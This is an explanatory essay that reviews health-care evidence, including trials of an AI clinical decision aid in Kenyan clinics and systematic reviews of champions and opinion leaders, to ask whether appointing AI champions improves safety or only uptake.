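# Internal champions and the safe use of AI: do they improve safety or only adoption?

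## What a champion is, and why uptake and safety are different questions

In health care and management, a champion is a staff member who promotes a particular change among colleagues and helps carry it out. Some champions volunteer, and managers appoint others. Hospitals and nursing homes have relied on them for decades to spread practices such as hand hygiene and to get staff using electronic records. Many organisations now ask enthusiastic employees to act as AI champions. They help colleagues use AI tools, and some employers also count on them to keep that use safe.

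Getting colleagues to use AI and getting them to use it safely are different jobs, and a person can do well at one and fail at the other. If an organisation appoints AI enthusiasts as champions, does its use of AI become safer, or only more common? Health care is a good place to look for an answer, because researchers there have tested champions in randomised trials and have sometimes measured patient outcomes as well as staff behaviour.

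### The champion and four neighbouring roles

*Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*, which introduced a prominent framework for studying organisational change, describes champions as people who commit themselves to a change, push it past colleagues' indifference or resistance, and believe in it strongly enough to risk their reputation. Many present-day champions fit that description only loosely. Shea (2021) notes in *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects of innovation champions* that champions historically emerged by themselves, out of belief in a cause, whereas organisations now often appoint them. *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions* covers 41 articles. Managers or project leaders chose the champions in 13 of them, and staff volunteered in 8.

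A typical hospital champion has a modest role. In *A Framework for Successful Adoption of Surgical Innovation*, staff at Royal Bournemouth Hospital in England say that wards have a diabetes champion, a manual-handling champion and an end-of-life champion, each the person to ask about that one subject.

An opinion leader is someone whom colleagues already regard as credible and influential, usually on many topics, before any particular change is proposed, whereas a champion works for one change. Researchers often identify opinion leaders by asking their colleagues. Yuan, Bradley and Nembhard (2015), in *A mixed methods study of how clinician 'super users' influence others*, asked staff in two medical units of a large academic hospital whom they turned to for advice, then observed nine influential clinicians who held no special role in the project. The distinction is blurry in practice. Hall,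 Flodgren and colleagues (2021), in *Champions for improved adherence to guidelines in long-term care homes*, describe champions as their colleagues' equals and opinion leaders as higher in rank. But *Improving case detection of tuberculosis in hospitalised Kenyan children* describes champions as usually being local opinion leaders, and recommends willing paediatricians and other mid-level managers for the role.

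A facilitator helps a group change by finding obstacles, planning, and adapting the new practice to local conditions. Facilitators need skill in managing change, but not necessarily a passion for the new practice. Some come from outside the organisation. Royal Bournemouth has an internal innovation facilitator for the whole hospital, but the role was so little known that staff reacted with anger and disappointment when they heard of it.

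A superuser has extra training on a system and gives colleagues technical help on the spot. Yuan and colleagues followed 15 nurse superusers while their hospital introduced a new electronic record. Six had volunteered on one unit, and managers had chosen the other nine on a second unit because they were good with technology.

An overseer watches a system in use, notices when it fails, reports the failure and can stop or override it. For example, at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the clinical quality team audited 100 randomly selected responses from an early version of an AI decision aid before Penda extended the tool, and the team reviews every safety report that staff file. Penda's peer champions for the tool are different people with a different task. A champion succeeds when colleagues use the tool well and often, whereas an overseer can succeed by finding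 a serious fault and stopping all use of the tool.

The usual picture of a good champion leaves out safety. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* describes the ideal champion as an insider who is personally committed to the change, works relentlessly for it, and has energy, enthusiasm and strong convictions. The description does not include noticing when the change is doing harm.

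### From champion to staff to patient

A champion usually affects patients indirectly, by changing what staff do. Uptake, adherence and safety outcomes measure different steps in this process. Uptake is how many people or units start using a practice or tool, and how often. Adherence is how closely staff follow the recommended practice, usually reported as the percentage of cases in which they followed it. A safety outcome is whether harm occurred, such as an infection, an injury, a death or a serious uncorrected error.

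Research on champions tends not to follow their effects as far as safety. Shea's model runs from a champion's commitment and experience, through the champion's performance and colleagues' engagement, to the champion's impact. The impacts listed include acceptability, adoption, penetration (how much of the target group uses the innovation), fidelity and cost, but not harm to patients. Shea assumes that the innovation is worth having, which is reasonable for a proven vaccine but much less so for a new AI tool.

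Staff can also adopt a tool without using it properly. Yuan and colleagues observed some superusers creating workarounds that undermined the appropriate use of a new record system, and one nurse said that staff were then not doing things the right way. A similar problem with AI is overreliance, where people accept a system's output without the checking it needs.

Penda's decision aid, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It checks the patient record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues in the same 15 clinics for whom it ran with its signals hidden. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

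At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. Penda then fixed technical faults and began a campaign that included peer champions. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, a large change in their behaviour, and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians who did not know which group a visit came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of the clinicians with the tool. Patients' reported outcomes differed little. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference within the range of chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

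Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of the tool in the same network with 9,691 patients, this time without any extra push to use it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval is wide enough that the tool may have usefully reduced failures or had no effect.

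### Why the effect shrinks along the way

This fading is what simple arithmetic predicts, even when everything works. For any practice that a champion promotes:

*change in harm = −(change in adherence × harm prevented per case treated) + new harm from the practice itself*

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients who should all receive a protective practice. After a champion starts work, adherence rises from 50% to 60%, so 100 more patients receive it. The practice prevents 2 harmful events for every 100 patients treated, so the hospital avoids about 2 events. If 10% of its patients had such an event before, the count falls from 100 to 98.

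The last term of the formula can cancel this benefit. If the practice also causes 1 new harmful event per 100 patients treated, half the benefit is gone. If it causes 3, a champion who does the job perfectly leaves the hospital with one more injured patient than before. For AI tools the term is certainly not zero. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and the experts judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases, so more compliance would probably have helped on balance. Still, the behaviour worth promoting is following good advice and rejecting bad advice, which a count of how often staff use a tool does not measure.

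Now suppose that researchers want to show that the champion in the invented hospital made patients safer. By the usual convention they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of patients each group needs is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the champion. With rates of 10% and 9.8%, n comes to about 350,000 per group. To detect the rise in adherence from 50% to 60%, the same formula gives about 385.

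The gap does not depend on the invented numbers. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, considered a hospital computer system that saves two lives per 1,000 admissions, where baseline mortality is 10%. They calculated that a study would need 700,000 patients in all to detect the effect. Two per 1,000 is not a low estimate. They cite a well-known American study in which one in 400 inpatients died because of deficiencies in their care. Halving that figure, an ambitious goal, would lower hospital mortality by little more than one death per 1,000 patients.

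A study of champions needs even more patients, because champions work on whole wards or hospitals. Patients in one hospital resemble each other, so each additional patient there adds less information than one from another hospital would. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation that is between sites. With 1,000 patients per site and a ρ of only 0.001, the 350,000 patients per group become about 700,000.

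Few trials come anywhere near that. Even a large trial, with 10,000 patients per group, would have about an 8% chance of detecting the two avoided events per 1,000, and its result would typically have a margin of error of some 8 events per 1,000 in either direction. Such a trial would very likely find "no significant difference" whether or not the champion helped, so that finding would not show that champions have no safety benefit. It would not justify assuming a benefit either, because the same margin leaves room for several additional injuries per 1,000.

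Lilford and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure adherence and infer the outcome where earlier research has firmly linked a practice to that outcome, as with clot-dissolving drugs given promptly after a stroke. Otherwise, somebody should confirm the link first. Hand hygiene and pressure-ulcer prevention have their own outcome research. For most AI tools, the harm prevented per use is unknown, so even a steep rise in use does not show that safety has improved.

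### How researchers produce the evidence

The weakest common design is the survey association, in which researchers ask many hospitals whether they have a champion and check whether those that do have better results. Well-run hospitals may be more likely both to have champions and to do well for other reasons, so researchers cannot separate the champion's effect from that of good management. Whether a hospital has a champion is also a crude measure. Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, found that most studies recorded only whether a champion was present, not what the champion did.

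A before-and-after study compares the same site at two times, so anything else that changed in between could explain the result. Years before it had an AI tool, Penda put rule-based reminders into its record system, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. Other quality work was under way at the time, so we can't tell how much of the rise the reminders caused.

Randomised trials deal with this by letting chance decide who gets the intervention. Because a champion influences everyone nearby, it makes sense to randomise whole wards, homes or hospitals, which is called a cluster-randomised trial. Agweyu and colleagues randomised individual clinicians within shared clinics, and they warn that clinicians may have shared ideas across the two groups, which would make the tool look less effective than it was. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the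 intervention, but in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Managers like this design because no site misses out. Analysts have to allow for background trends, because more sites have the intervention in later months.

Randomisation alone does not show what a champion contributed, because most champions work inside a multicomponent intervention, a bundle of measures such as training, reminders and feedback that researchers test together. At Penda the reduction in treatment errors was about 4% in the first month and 13% once the champions were active. But by then Penda had also made the software faster, adjusted the alerts, given clinicians personal coaching and sent each one a score that ranked them against their peers. To isolate the champion's effect, a trial has to compare the package with the same package minus the champion, and few researchers have run such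 a trial.

Reviewers who pool such studies usually grade the certainty of the evidence with a system called GRADE, which has four grades: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then mark it down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect comparisons, imprecise estimates and signs that disappointing studies went unpublished. Careful reviewers word their findings to match the grade, writing that an intervention "probably" improves something at moderate certainty and "may" improve it at low certainty. A low grade means the studies leave the true effect uncertain, so it could be large or nil.

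## Thirty-five studies of champions in health care

Santos and colleagues, based at the University of Ottawa, wanted to know what champions achieve apart from the training, reminders and feedback that usually come with them. They searched eight databases for work published up to October 2020, screened 7,566 titles and abstracts, read 2,090 articles in full and kept 35 studies. A study qualified if it took place in health care, reported quantitative results and tested the effect of people explicitly called champions. Unpublished theses were also eligible, but studies of facilitators or superusers who did the same work under another title were not.

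The studies measured outcomes ranging from staff flu vaccination to deaths after heart attacks, so the reviewers could not sensibly average the results. Instead, they counted how many studies found a benefit and how many did not. They drew a conclusion about a type of result only if at least four studies had measured it. Champions counted as effective if at least 60% of those studies found a statistically significant benefit, and as ineffective if at least 60% found no significant effect or a significant harm. Anything in between was "mixed". When one study reported several results, the reviewers used the same percentages to classify that study.

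Vote counting ignores the size of an effect, which can make champions look less effective than they are. Lago and colleagues surveyed 103 Italian neonatal intensive care units about pain relief during 11 procedures. For each procedure, the odds of giving pain relief routinely were 1.6 to 3.7 times as high in units with a champion, but the difference was significant for only 6. Six of 11 is 55%, so the study counted as "mixed". In a study of heart-attack drugs at 44 Kansas hospitals, all four comparisons favoured hospitals with a physician champion, but only one was significant, so the study counted as "no effect". Santos and colleagues rated both studies weak on other grounds, but a "mixed" verdict under this method does not mean that the average effect was zero.

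### What a yes-or-no question about champions can show

Twenty-five of the 35 studies measured champions with a single question about whether one was present. Most of the studies were surveys that collected data from each site only once. Only one was a cluster-randomised trial. Bentz and colleagues randomly assigned 19 Oregon clinics to receive, or not receive, feedback drawn from electronic records on how often staff referred smokers to a telephone quitline. They also asked clinic managers whether the clinic had a champion. The odds of a referral were 3.4 times as high in clinics that had one. Clinics had decided for themselves whether to have a champion, so this result is only an association, as it would be in a survey.

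A made-up example shows how misleading such an association can be. Suppose there are 100 hospitals. In the 50 well-run ones, 14% of heart-attack patients die, and in the 50 badly run ones, 16% die. Forty of the well-run hospitals have a champion, but only 10 of the badly run ones do. Suppose also that champions have no effect on deaths. Hospitals with a champion will have an average death rate of 14.4%, and hospitals without one 15.6%. A survey would find a gap of 1.2 percentage points, which would be highly statistically significant with enough hospitals. Researchers can adjust for management quality if they have measured it, but they rarely measure it well.

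The bias can also make champions look less effective than they are, because an organisation may appoint one when something is going badly. Among 203 American cystic fibrosis centres, those that reported a designated champion had about half the odds of applying a guideline on helping patients' parents to stop smoking. It seems likelier that some centres named a champion because they were struggling with the guideline than that the champions put their colleagues off, but the survey cannot settle it.

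Even the wording of a survey question can change whether champions appear to make a difference. Alidina and colleagues asked 368 operating-room staff about checklists and other aids for emergencies. Respondents who picked a champion from a list of things that had helped were no more likely than others to report regular use of the aids, but those who picked the lack of a champion from a list of obstacles had less than half the odds of reporting regular use.

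Santos and colleagues also found that none of the 35 studies assessed whether staff had enough contact with the champion for an effect to be plausible, or whether staff thought the champion's work had helped them. Nine studies gave the champion's profession. Only four involved champions appointed for the purpose, and two of those four described what the champions did.

### Organisations, staff and patients

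The reviewers sorted the results by whose behaviour or health the study had measured. Four categories had enough studies for a verdict.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Significant benefit | Verdict under the 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake by whole organisations | 7 | 5 | Effective |
| Staff use of a practice or tool | 17 | 8 | Mixed |
| Staff knowledge and attitudes | 4 | 2 | Mixed |
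| Patient outcomes | 6 | 3 | Mixed |

The result for organisations is the most favourable one in the review. For example, Tierney and colleagues found that paediatric practices with a champion had 1.85 times the odds of using reminder systems for children's vaccinations, and public health clinics with one had three times the odds. But if one of the five positive studies had come out differently, the share would have been 4 of 7, or 57%, and the verdict would have been "mixed". Organisations that adopt a new programme also often name somebody to lead it, so a later survey can find both the programme and the champion without showing that the champion came first.

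Of the 17 studies of staff behaviour, eight found a benefit, six had mixed results, two found nothing and one, the cystic fibrosis survey, found that staff in places with champions did less. The best-designed of the eight is a Canadian hospital study by Slaunwhite and colleagues. They paired 46 units by size, function and the previous year's flu vaccination rate, then randomly assigned a trained champion to one unit in each pair. Staff vaccination was 11 percentage points higher in the units with champions. This is good evidence that a champion can persuade colleagues to accept a simple, one-off action, but the study gives no figure for flu among patients.

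One plausible reason champions do better with organisations than with staff is that a few people decide whether to adopt a programme, and a champion can lobby them. Changing daily practice means persuading many people to work differently and to keep doing so. Santos and colleagues cite interviews by Damschroder and colleagues, who concluded that one well-placed champion may be enough to bring in a new technology, but that changing behaviour may require several champions from different professions.

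All six studies of patient outcomes were observational, and three found a benefit. Two of these were an Israeli survey of bloodstream infections in intensive care and a survey of heart-attack deaths. In the third, by Hung and colleagues, 4,735 primary care patients reported better general health and fewer unhealthy days if their practice had a health-promotion champion. That result is hard to interpret because a practice's patients may differ in wealth and illness for many reasons unrelated to its champion. The reviewers classed another large study, which measured harm, under "system outcomes". Across 1,160 American hospitals, harms such as readmissions fell further where more staff held fellowships in quality improvement, some of them as champions. The hospitals reported their own harms and there was no control group. Counting that study with the patient outcomes would mean 4 of 7 found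 a benefit, which is still "mixed".

### Three studies that measured both use and outcomes

The studies led by Whitebird, Goff and Ward bear most directly on whether champions improve safety or only uptake, because each measured both what staff did and what happened to patients at the same sites. All three found more use or better adherence where there was a champion, and none found a significant improvement for patients.

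Ward and colleagues studied diabetes care in 109 medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Each centre's quality manager rated the presence of a champion on a five-point scale. Centres with higher ratings did more of the recommended checks, such as blood-sugar tests and examinations of the feet and eyes. Their patients did not have better control of blood sugar, cholesterol or blood pressure, and were no more likely to be non-smokers. The estimate was slightly unfavourable, but well within the range of chance. This is the clearest of the three cases. A blood test helps a patient only if somebody acts on the result, and staff can carry out every recommended check without changing the treatment.

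Goff and colleagues compared 80 children's practices in Massachusetts on scores that ran from zero to three. Practices with a designated quality champion scored 0.2 higher on adherence to recommended treatment, which was significant, and 0.09 higher on patient experience, which was not. Patient experience scores measure how families felt about their care, so the study provides little evidence about harm.

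Whitebird and colleagues followed a depression programme in 42 Minnesota clinics that belonged to 14 medical groups. More patients entered the programme where the clinic had a strong champion among its primary care clinicians (correlation 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.86). The correlation with recovery at six months was 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.77). These intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 14 data points, one for each medical group, and with so few points a correlation of 0.40 could easily be real or due to chance. The recovery measure can also miss a champion's benefit, because it was the share of patients in the programme who recovered. A champion who brings twice as many people into a programme that works will roughly double the number who recover without changing that share.

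Only Ward's study shows with any clarity that staff can follow a guideline more closely without any visible gain for patients. The other two studies are consistent with that pattern, but also with a modest benefit that they were too small to detect.

### Does "mixed" survive the removal of weak studies?

Santos and colleagues repeated their count without the five studies they had rated weak and reported that none of their conclusions changed. By their own rule, however, the verdict on patient outcomes should have changed from "mixed" to "ineffective". Two of the three studies that found a benefit, the Israeli infection survey by Ben-David and colleagues and the heart-attack survey by Bradley and colleagues, were among the weak ones. Removing them leaves four studies, the minimum for a verdict. Three of the four (75%) found no benefit, which is above the 60% threshold.

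The review grew out of a master's thesis, *Are Champions an Effective Strategy for Improving Knowledge Use and Outcomes* (Santos, 2021), which contains the same discrepancy. Its supplementary tables list the remaining four studies as "overall not significant", but its main text, like the published article, reports that the conclusions stayed the same.

The thesis also shows how each study got its quality score, which reveals a second problem. Reviewers answered eight questions about each survey and gave two points for every "yes". The heart-attack study has seven "yes" answers, so it should have 14 points out of 16, a score of 0.88 and a rating of "strong". The table gives it 7 points, a score of 0.44 and a rating of "weak". Other surveys with seven "yes" answers have 14 points in the same table, so this looks like an arithmetic error. The published article kept the "weak" rating.

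Correcting the slip does not restore the conclusion. If only the infection survey drops out, three of the remaining five studies are null, which is exactly 60%, and the rule again gives a verdict of ineffective. But that verdict is fragile, because 60% is the threshold and a change to one study could alter the result. Two of the null studies, Goff's and Whitebird's, scored 0.5, the lowest score that escaped a "weak" rating. A slightly stricter cut-off would have removed both and left too few studies for any verdict. The word "ineffective" also claims more than these studies can support, since the rule treats a study too small to find a benefit the same as one that has ruled a benefit out. The recount does show that the evidence for better patient outcomes is weaker than three positive studies out of six suggests, and that much of it rests on the heart-attack survey.

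### Heart-attack deaths and the nurse champion

Elizabeth Bradley and her colleagues at Yale studied why heart-attack patients die twice as often at some American hospitals as at others. *Hospital Cultural and Organizational Characteristics Correlate with Important Mortality Differences* (Pierson, 2012) describes their method. They drew 600 hospitals at random, found that 10 had closed, and asked the chief executives of the other 590 to name the person most involved in improving heart-attack care. That person filled in a web survey. Of the 537 hospitals that replied, Santos and colleagues count 533 in the analysis. The researchers compared the answers with each hospital's 30-day death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The average rate was 15.4%, and hospitals ranged from 11.5% to 21.7%.

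The champions in this survey were unusual because they promoted a safety outcome rather than one practice or tool. Hospitals were asked whether they had physician or nurse champions whose focus was lowering deaths among heart-attack patients. *Strategies to reduce hospital 30-day risk-standardized mortality rates* (Bradley, Sipsma and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up, used the same question.

Hospitals with only a nurse champion had the highest death rate, 16.2%. The researchers used them as the reference group, so every published figure is a comparison with them. For a hospital deciding whether to appoint a champion, the comparison with hospitals that had none matters more, and it can be found by subtraction.

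| Champions for heart-attack care | Difference in death rate from nurse champion alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Difference from no champion |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse only | reference | 0.70 higher |
| None | 0.70 lower (0.14 to 1.25) | reference |
| Physician only | 0.73 lower (0.06 to 1.40) | 0.04 lower |
| Physician and nurse | 0.88 lower (0.32 to 1.44) | 0.19 lower |

In the third column, hospitals with both kinds of champion had the lowest death rate, but it was only 0.19 points below the rate in hospitals with none. The published figures include no test of that difference. A rough margin of error can be calculated from the standard deviation between hospitals (1.5 points) and the follow-up survey, in which about half the hospitals had both kinds and a quarter to a third had neither. It is about 0.3 points in either direction, which is larger than the difference.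 A hospital with no champion could not conclude from this study that appointing two would save lives.

Most of the headline effect therefore comes from the poor results of hospitals with only a nurse champion, and there were few of them. In the 2013 follow-up, just 17 hospitals, under 5% of those answering, were in this group. A similar share of the original sample would be 25 to 30 hospitals, and a group of that size would produce intervals as wide as those in the table.

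Authority is the obvious explanation. Doctors decide most of what happens to a heart-attack patient in the first hours, and a nurse may have little power to change their decisions. One of the other 35 studies fits this explanation well. Campbell and colleagues appointed six nurse champions for four weeks in an American intensive care unit that was trying to detect sepsis earlier. The nurses' compliance with screening rose sharply, but the physicians, who had to start the treatment protocol for patients with severe sepsis, did so no more often than before. It was a small before-and-after study in one hospital, but it measured both professions.

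Lack of authority could explain why a nurse champion has no effect, but not why hospitals with one did worse than hospitals with no champion. Confounding is a better candidate for that. A hospital that gives the problem of heart-attack deaths to a nurse alone may be one where the doctors have not taken it up, or one that is short of money and specialists. Bradley gave a similar explanation for another result in the same survey, which found higher death rates where intensive-care nurses also staffed the catheterisation laboratory, the unit that reopens blocked arteries. She thought this might be a sign of limited resources and too little specialisation, as Ryan (2012) reports in *Certain Hospital Management Strategies Associated With Higher MI Survival Rates*. A hospital could also have appointed its nurse champion because too many patients were dying.

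The survey also found lower death rates where clinicians met ambulance staff every month to review cases (by 0.70 points) and where the hospital encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively (by 0.84 points). In Ryan's interview, Bradley stressed this kind of culture more than having a quality-improvement team. Before the survey, researchers interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals with very high or very low death rates. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health-care foundation, summarises their main finding as the importance of a culture that supports good care, teamwork and coordination. Such a culture is likely to produce a doctor and a nurse who both take responsibility for heart-attack deaths. They may also add something to it, but a single survey cannot separate their effect from the culture's.

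Santos and colleagues wrote that none of the 35 studies reported worse outcomes from using champions. The nurse-only hospitals are an exception, because having only a nurse champion was associated with worse outcomes. For the reasons just given, this is weak evidence that a nurse champion does harm, but it is no weaker than the evidence in the same table that a pair of champions helps.

### Why an earlier review was more favourable

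Miech, Rattray and colleagues (2018), in *Inside help*, reached a more favorable conclusion four years earlier. They searched the medical database MEDLINE and gathered 199 articles from 1980 to 2016. More than 80% of these named a champion as one of the key factors in a successful change. They concluded that champions are "necessary but not sufficient" for successful change.

Much of the gap comes from the kind of study each team accepted. Miech and colleagues included case studies, interviews and accounts of single projects. People asked why a project went well will often name the colleague who pushed hardest for it. Fewer people write up failed projects, which have champions too. The same caution applies to a 2020 review by Wood and colleagues of champions in addiction and mental health services, where the evidence that champions influenced staff came from four qualitative studies. Such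 studies are good for describing how a champion works, but they cannot show what would have happened without one.

The two teams also interpreted the same results differently. Miech and colleagues listed seven studies that reported odds ratios for champions, and counted six as positive. Six of the seven also appear among Santos's 35. In one, Chang and colleagues studied three models of depression care in veterans' clinics. Clinics with a champion had more than twice the odds of having adopted one of the models, but did not differ significantly on the other two. Miech and colleagues listed only the favourable result, while Santos and colleagues counted all three and did not class the study as positive. The same happened with a survey of vaccination by non-physician staff, which found a significant link with champions for one programme but not for another. Miech and colleagues also pooled results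 for organisations, staff and patients, and did not grade the quality of the studies, so weak and strong evidence counted equally.

The claim that champions are necessary is the hardest to defend. To support it, researchers would have to look for successes without a champion and find none. In the heart-attack survey, hospitals without champions did about as well as hospitals with both kinds. In one of Miech's sources, a study of a weight-loss programme in 22 veterans' hospitals, four combinations of conditions led to success, and Miech and colleagues mention a physician champion in only one of them. Santos disputes the claim directly in the thesis, but the published article is softer and describes its conclusions as similar to those of the earlier reviews.

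The strongest evidence in Miech's review comes from four studies that assigned champions at random, including Slaunwhite's vaccination study. The largest, by Acolet and colleagues, covered the care of babies born before 27 weeks in 180 British neonatal units. All the units received the same report, slides and position statement on good care. In 87 of them, the researchers also recruited volunteer clinicians and trained them as champions. This comes close to the ideal comparison of a package with and without a champion, but it cannot separate the effect of the champions from that of their training.

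In the units with champions, babies arrived in intensive care 0.29 °C warmer, and staff were 27% more likely to deliver the baby's body into a plastic bag to keep it warm. Both differences were significant. Early use of surfactant, a drug that helps immature lungs to open, and an ideal resuscitation team at the birth were also more common with champions, by 30% and 18%, but these differences were not significant. Warmth matters to a very premature baby, so this trial went a step further than most in measuring the champions' effect on patients, but its four main outcomes did not include deaths.

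Naylor and colleagues tested champions outside health care, in a physical activity programme in Canadian primary schools. In the second phase, pupils in the three schools with a teacher as champion had 138 minutes of physical activity a week, against 155 in four schools with an outside facilitator and 91 in schools that carried on as usual. Both kinds of support worked, and they did not differ significantly, but with so few schools the trial cannot show whether it mattered that the champion was an insider. In the fourth study, in Australian aged-care homes, staff in the homes with champions recognised more of the residents who were depressed but also wrongly identified far more of the others as depressed, which is a reason to doubt that enthusiasm is a safeguard.

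### Choosing, training and supporting champions

If champions work in some places and not in others, organisations need to know whom to choose and how to prepare them, but there is surprisingly little research on either. *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions*, a 2025 review of work up to February of that year, found that the 41 articles described champions' characteristics, training and responsibilities sparsely and vaguely. Most of the articles came from a single site. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, also from 2025, looked only at randomised trials. It found only 15 cluster-randomised trials that involved a local champion, even with "champion" defined broadly enough to include facilitators, coaches, opinion leaders and several other roles.

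Luz and colleagues, cited in Santos's thesis, found that nurses who volunteered as champions had longer service, more confidence and more enthusiasm than nurses appointed by managers, and promoted more novel projects. These are reasons to choose volunteers, but the finding does not show that their projects were better for patients, and a preference for novel projects is a doubtful qualification where the new thing might cause harm.

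Practical competence may matter more than advocacy. Westrick and colleagues asked staff at 104 American community pharmacies to rate the strategic and operational competence of the person championing an in-house vaccination service. Strategic competence meant commitment, advocacy and the ability to win resources, while operational competence meant knowing the service, running it and settling conflicts. Only the operational rating was associated with a better fit between the service and the rest of the pharmacy's work. Pharmacies with strategic champions were more likely to have evaluated the service formally, but neither rating predicted whether the service would last. These are opinions from a single survey, so they only suggest what to look for in a champion.

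Several studies in Miech's review cast doubt on whether one champion is enough. Soo and colleagues found that hospitals needed a senior executive, a manager and a frontline clinician, each using their own position and contacts. A wellness programme for firefighters took hold where it had both a keen local champion and a fire chief willing to let it go ahead. *Adapting an Intervention to Improve Acute Myocardial Infarction Care in Tanzania* describes how a team planning a heart-attack care programme first had one nurse in mind, then realised that the work was too much for one person. They split it between a physician, who would deal with obstacles among the doctors, and a nurse, who would do the same among the nurses. This division looks sensible given the sepsis study, where nurse champions influenced only the nurses.

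The organisation around the champion also matters. In the 2025 review of collaborative practices, most of the things that helped or hindered champions were in the organisation rather than the innovation. Results can vary even when every site has a champion. In an American trial of advance care planning, in which patients discuss their wishes for future treatment, each clinic named a primary care champion to link the researchers with staff and guide the new workflow. *Developing archetypes for key roles in a pragmatic trial* reports that these champions had variable success in making the programme part of their clinics' work. In response, the researchers built a composite portrait of the champion, so that they could learn from the successes and difficulties without exposing individuals.

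Soni and colleagues followed 648 newborns in an Indian intensive care unit to see what happened when champions left. Two champions had trained nurses there in skin-to-skin care and shown mothers educational videos. After they left, the odds that a mother gave skin-to-skin care fell by about half, and mothers who gave it did so for about an hour and a half less each day. Breastfeeding, which the champions had also promoted, did not change significantly.

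## Respected colleagues as persuaders: randomised trials of opinion leaders

Most research on champions relies on surveys, but researchers have tested opinion leaders, the colleagues whom staff already trust, in randomised trials since about 1980. In *Local opinion leaders*, Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 of these trials for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health care. Twenty of the trials took place in the United States or Canada. Most were in hospitals, and most tried to change what doctors did.

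Flodgren and colleagues deliberately excluded champions, whom they regard as management appointees who may sway colleagues through rank rather than respect. This distinction is too simple, since many champions volunteer and some are influential in their own right. Still, the results apply best to champions whom colleagues already turn to for advice, because enthusiasts whom nobody consults have little in common with the opinion leaders in these trials.

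### Asking colleagues whom they trust

Most of the research teams found their opinion leaders by the sociometric method, in which members of a professional group name the colleagues who fit certain descriptions. The usual questionnaire dates from 1978 and describes people who are educationally influential, knowledgeable and humanistic. The researchers count the nominations and approach whoever passes a set threshold, so people cannot volunteer and managers have no say in the selection.

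The weak point is that many people do not answer, with response rates ranging from 30% to 67%. In a Canadian trial on heart drugs, Majumdar and colleagues faxed a one-page questionnaire to 788 physicians, and 30% replied. Those who replied trusted the five specialists recruited for the trial, but the other 550 or so may not have. Lists of opinion leaders also go out of date as influence shifts.

The informant method, in which researchers ask a few well-placed people who the influential colleagues are, takes less work than a full sociometric survey. Adherence improved by a median of 11 percentage points in trials that used informants and 10 in trials that used the survey. These figures give no reason to prefer the survey, although they compare different trials. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own influence, which is the nearest equivalent to calling for volunteers. Only one of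 the 24 research teams did this, in combination with informants, so the trials provide almost no evidence about persuaders who put themselves forward.

### A gain of about 11 points

For each outcome, Flodgren and colleagues calculated an adjusted risk difference:

*adjusted risk difference = (gap between the groups after the intervention) − (gap between the groups before it)*

If a trial had several main outcomes, the reviewers used its median result, and then they took the median across the 18 trials with usable figures. Adherence improved by a median of 10.8 percentage points more in the groups with opinion leaders, and the middle half of the trials fell between 3.5 and 14.6. If staff had been following a recommendation for 50 of every 100 patients, they would now follow it for about 61. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate because many of the trials had a high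 or moderate risk of bias, but the gain was about the same in the sounder trials (11.5 points) as in the others (11.0).

| Comparison | Trials | Median gain in adherence, in points | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion leaders, alone or in a package, against any comparison | 18 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Opinion leaders alone against nothing | 5 | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leaders alone against one other measure | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
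| A package with opinion leaders against the same package without them | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| A package with opinion leaders against nothing | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

The fourth row is the comparison that research on champions mostly lacks. It has the lowest median, and the reviewers suggest that it may be the best estimate of what opinion leaders themselves contribute. They list gains of 7 to 13 points for three of its five trials, 25 for a fourth and 8 for the fifth, a trial of diabetes care. But the published lower quartile is negative, which would be impossible if all five were gains, so at least one is probably a loss printed without its minus sign. Treating the diabetes result as a loss nearly reproduces the published median and quartiles. If that is the error, adding an opinion leader to a training programme made adherence worse in that trial.

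The evidence for opinion leaders working alone is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. Stross and colleagues ran three of the five randomised trials between 1980 and 1985. Flodgren and colleagues rated all three at high risk of bias and noted that the analyses did not account for similarities between patients in the same cluster.

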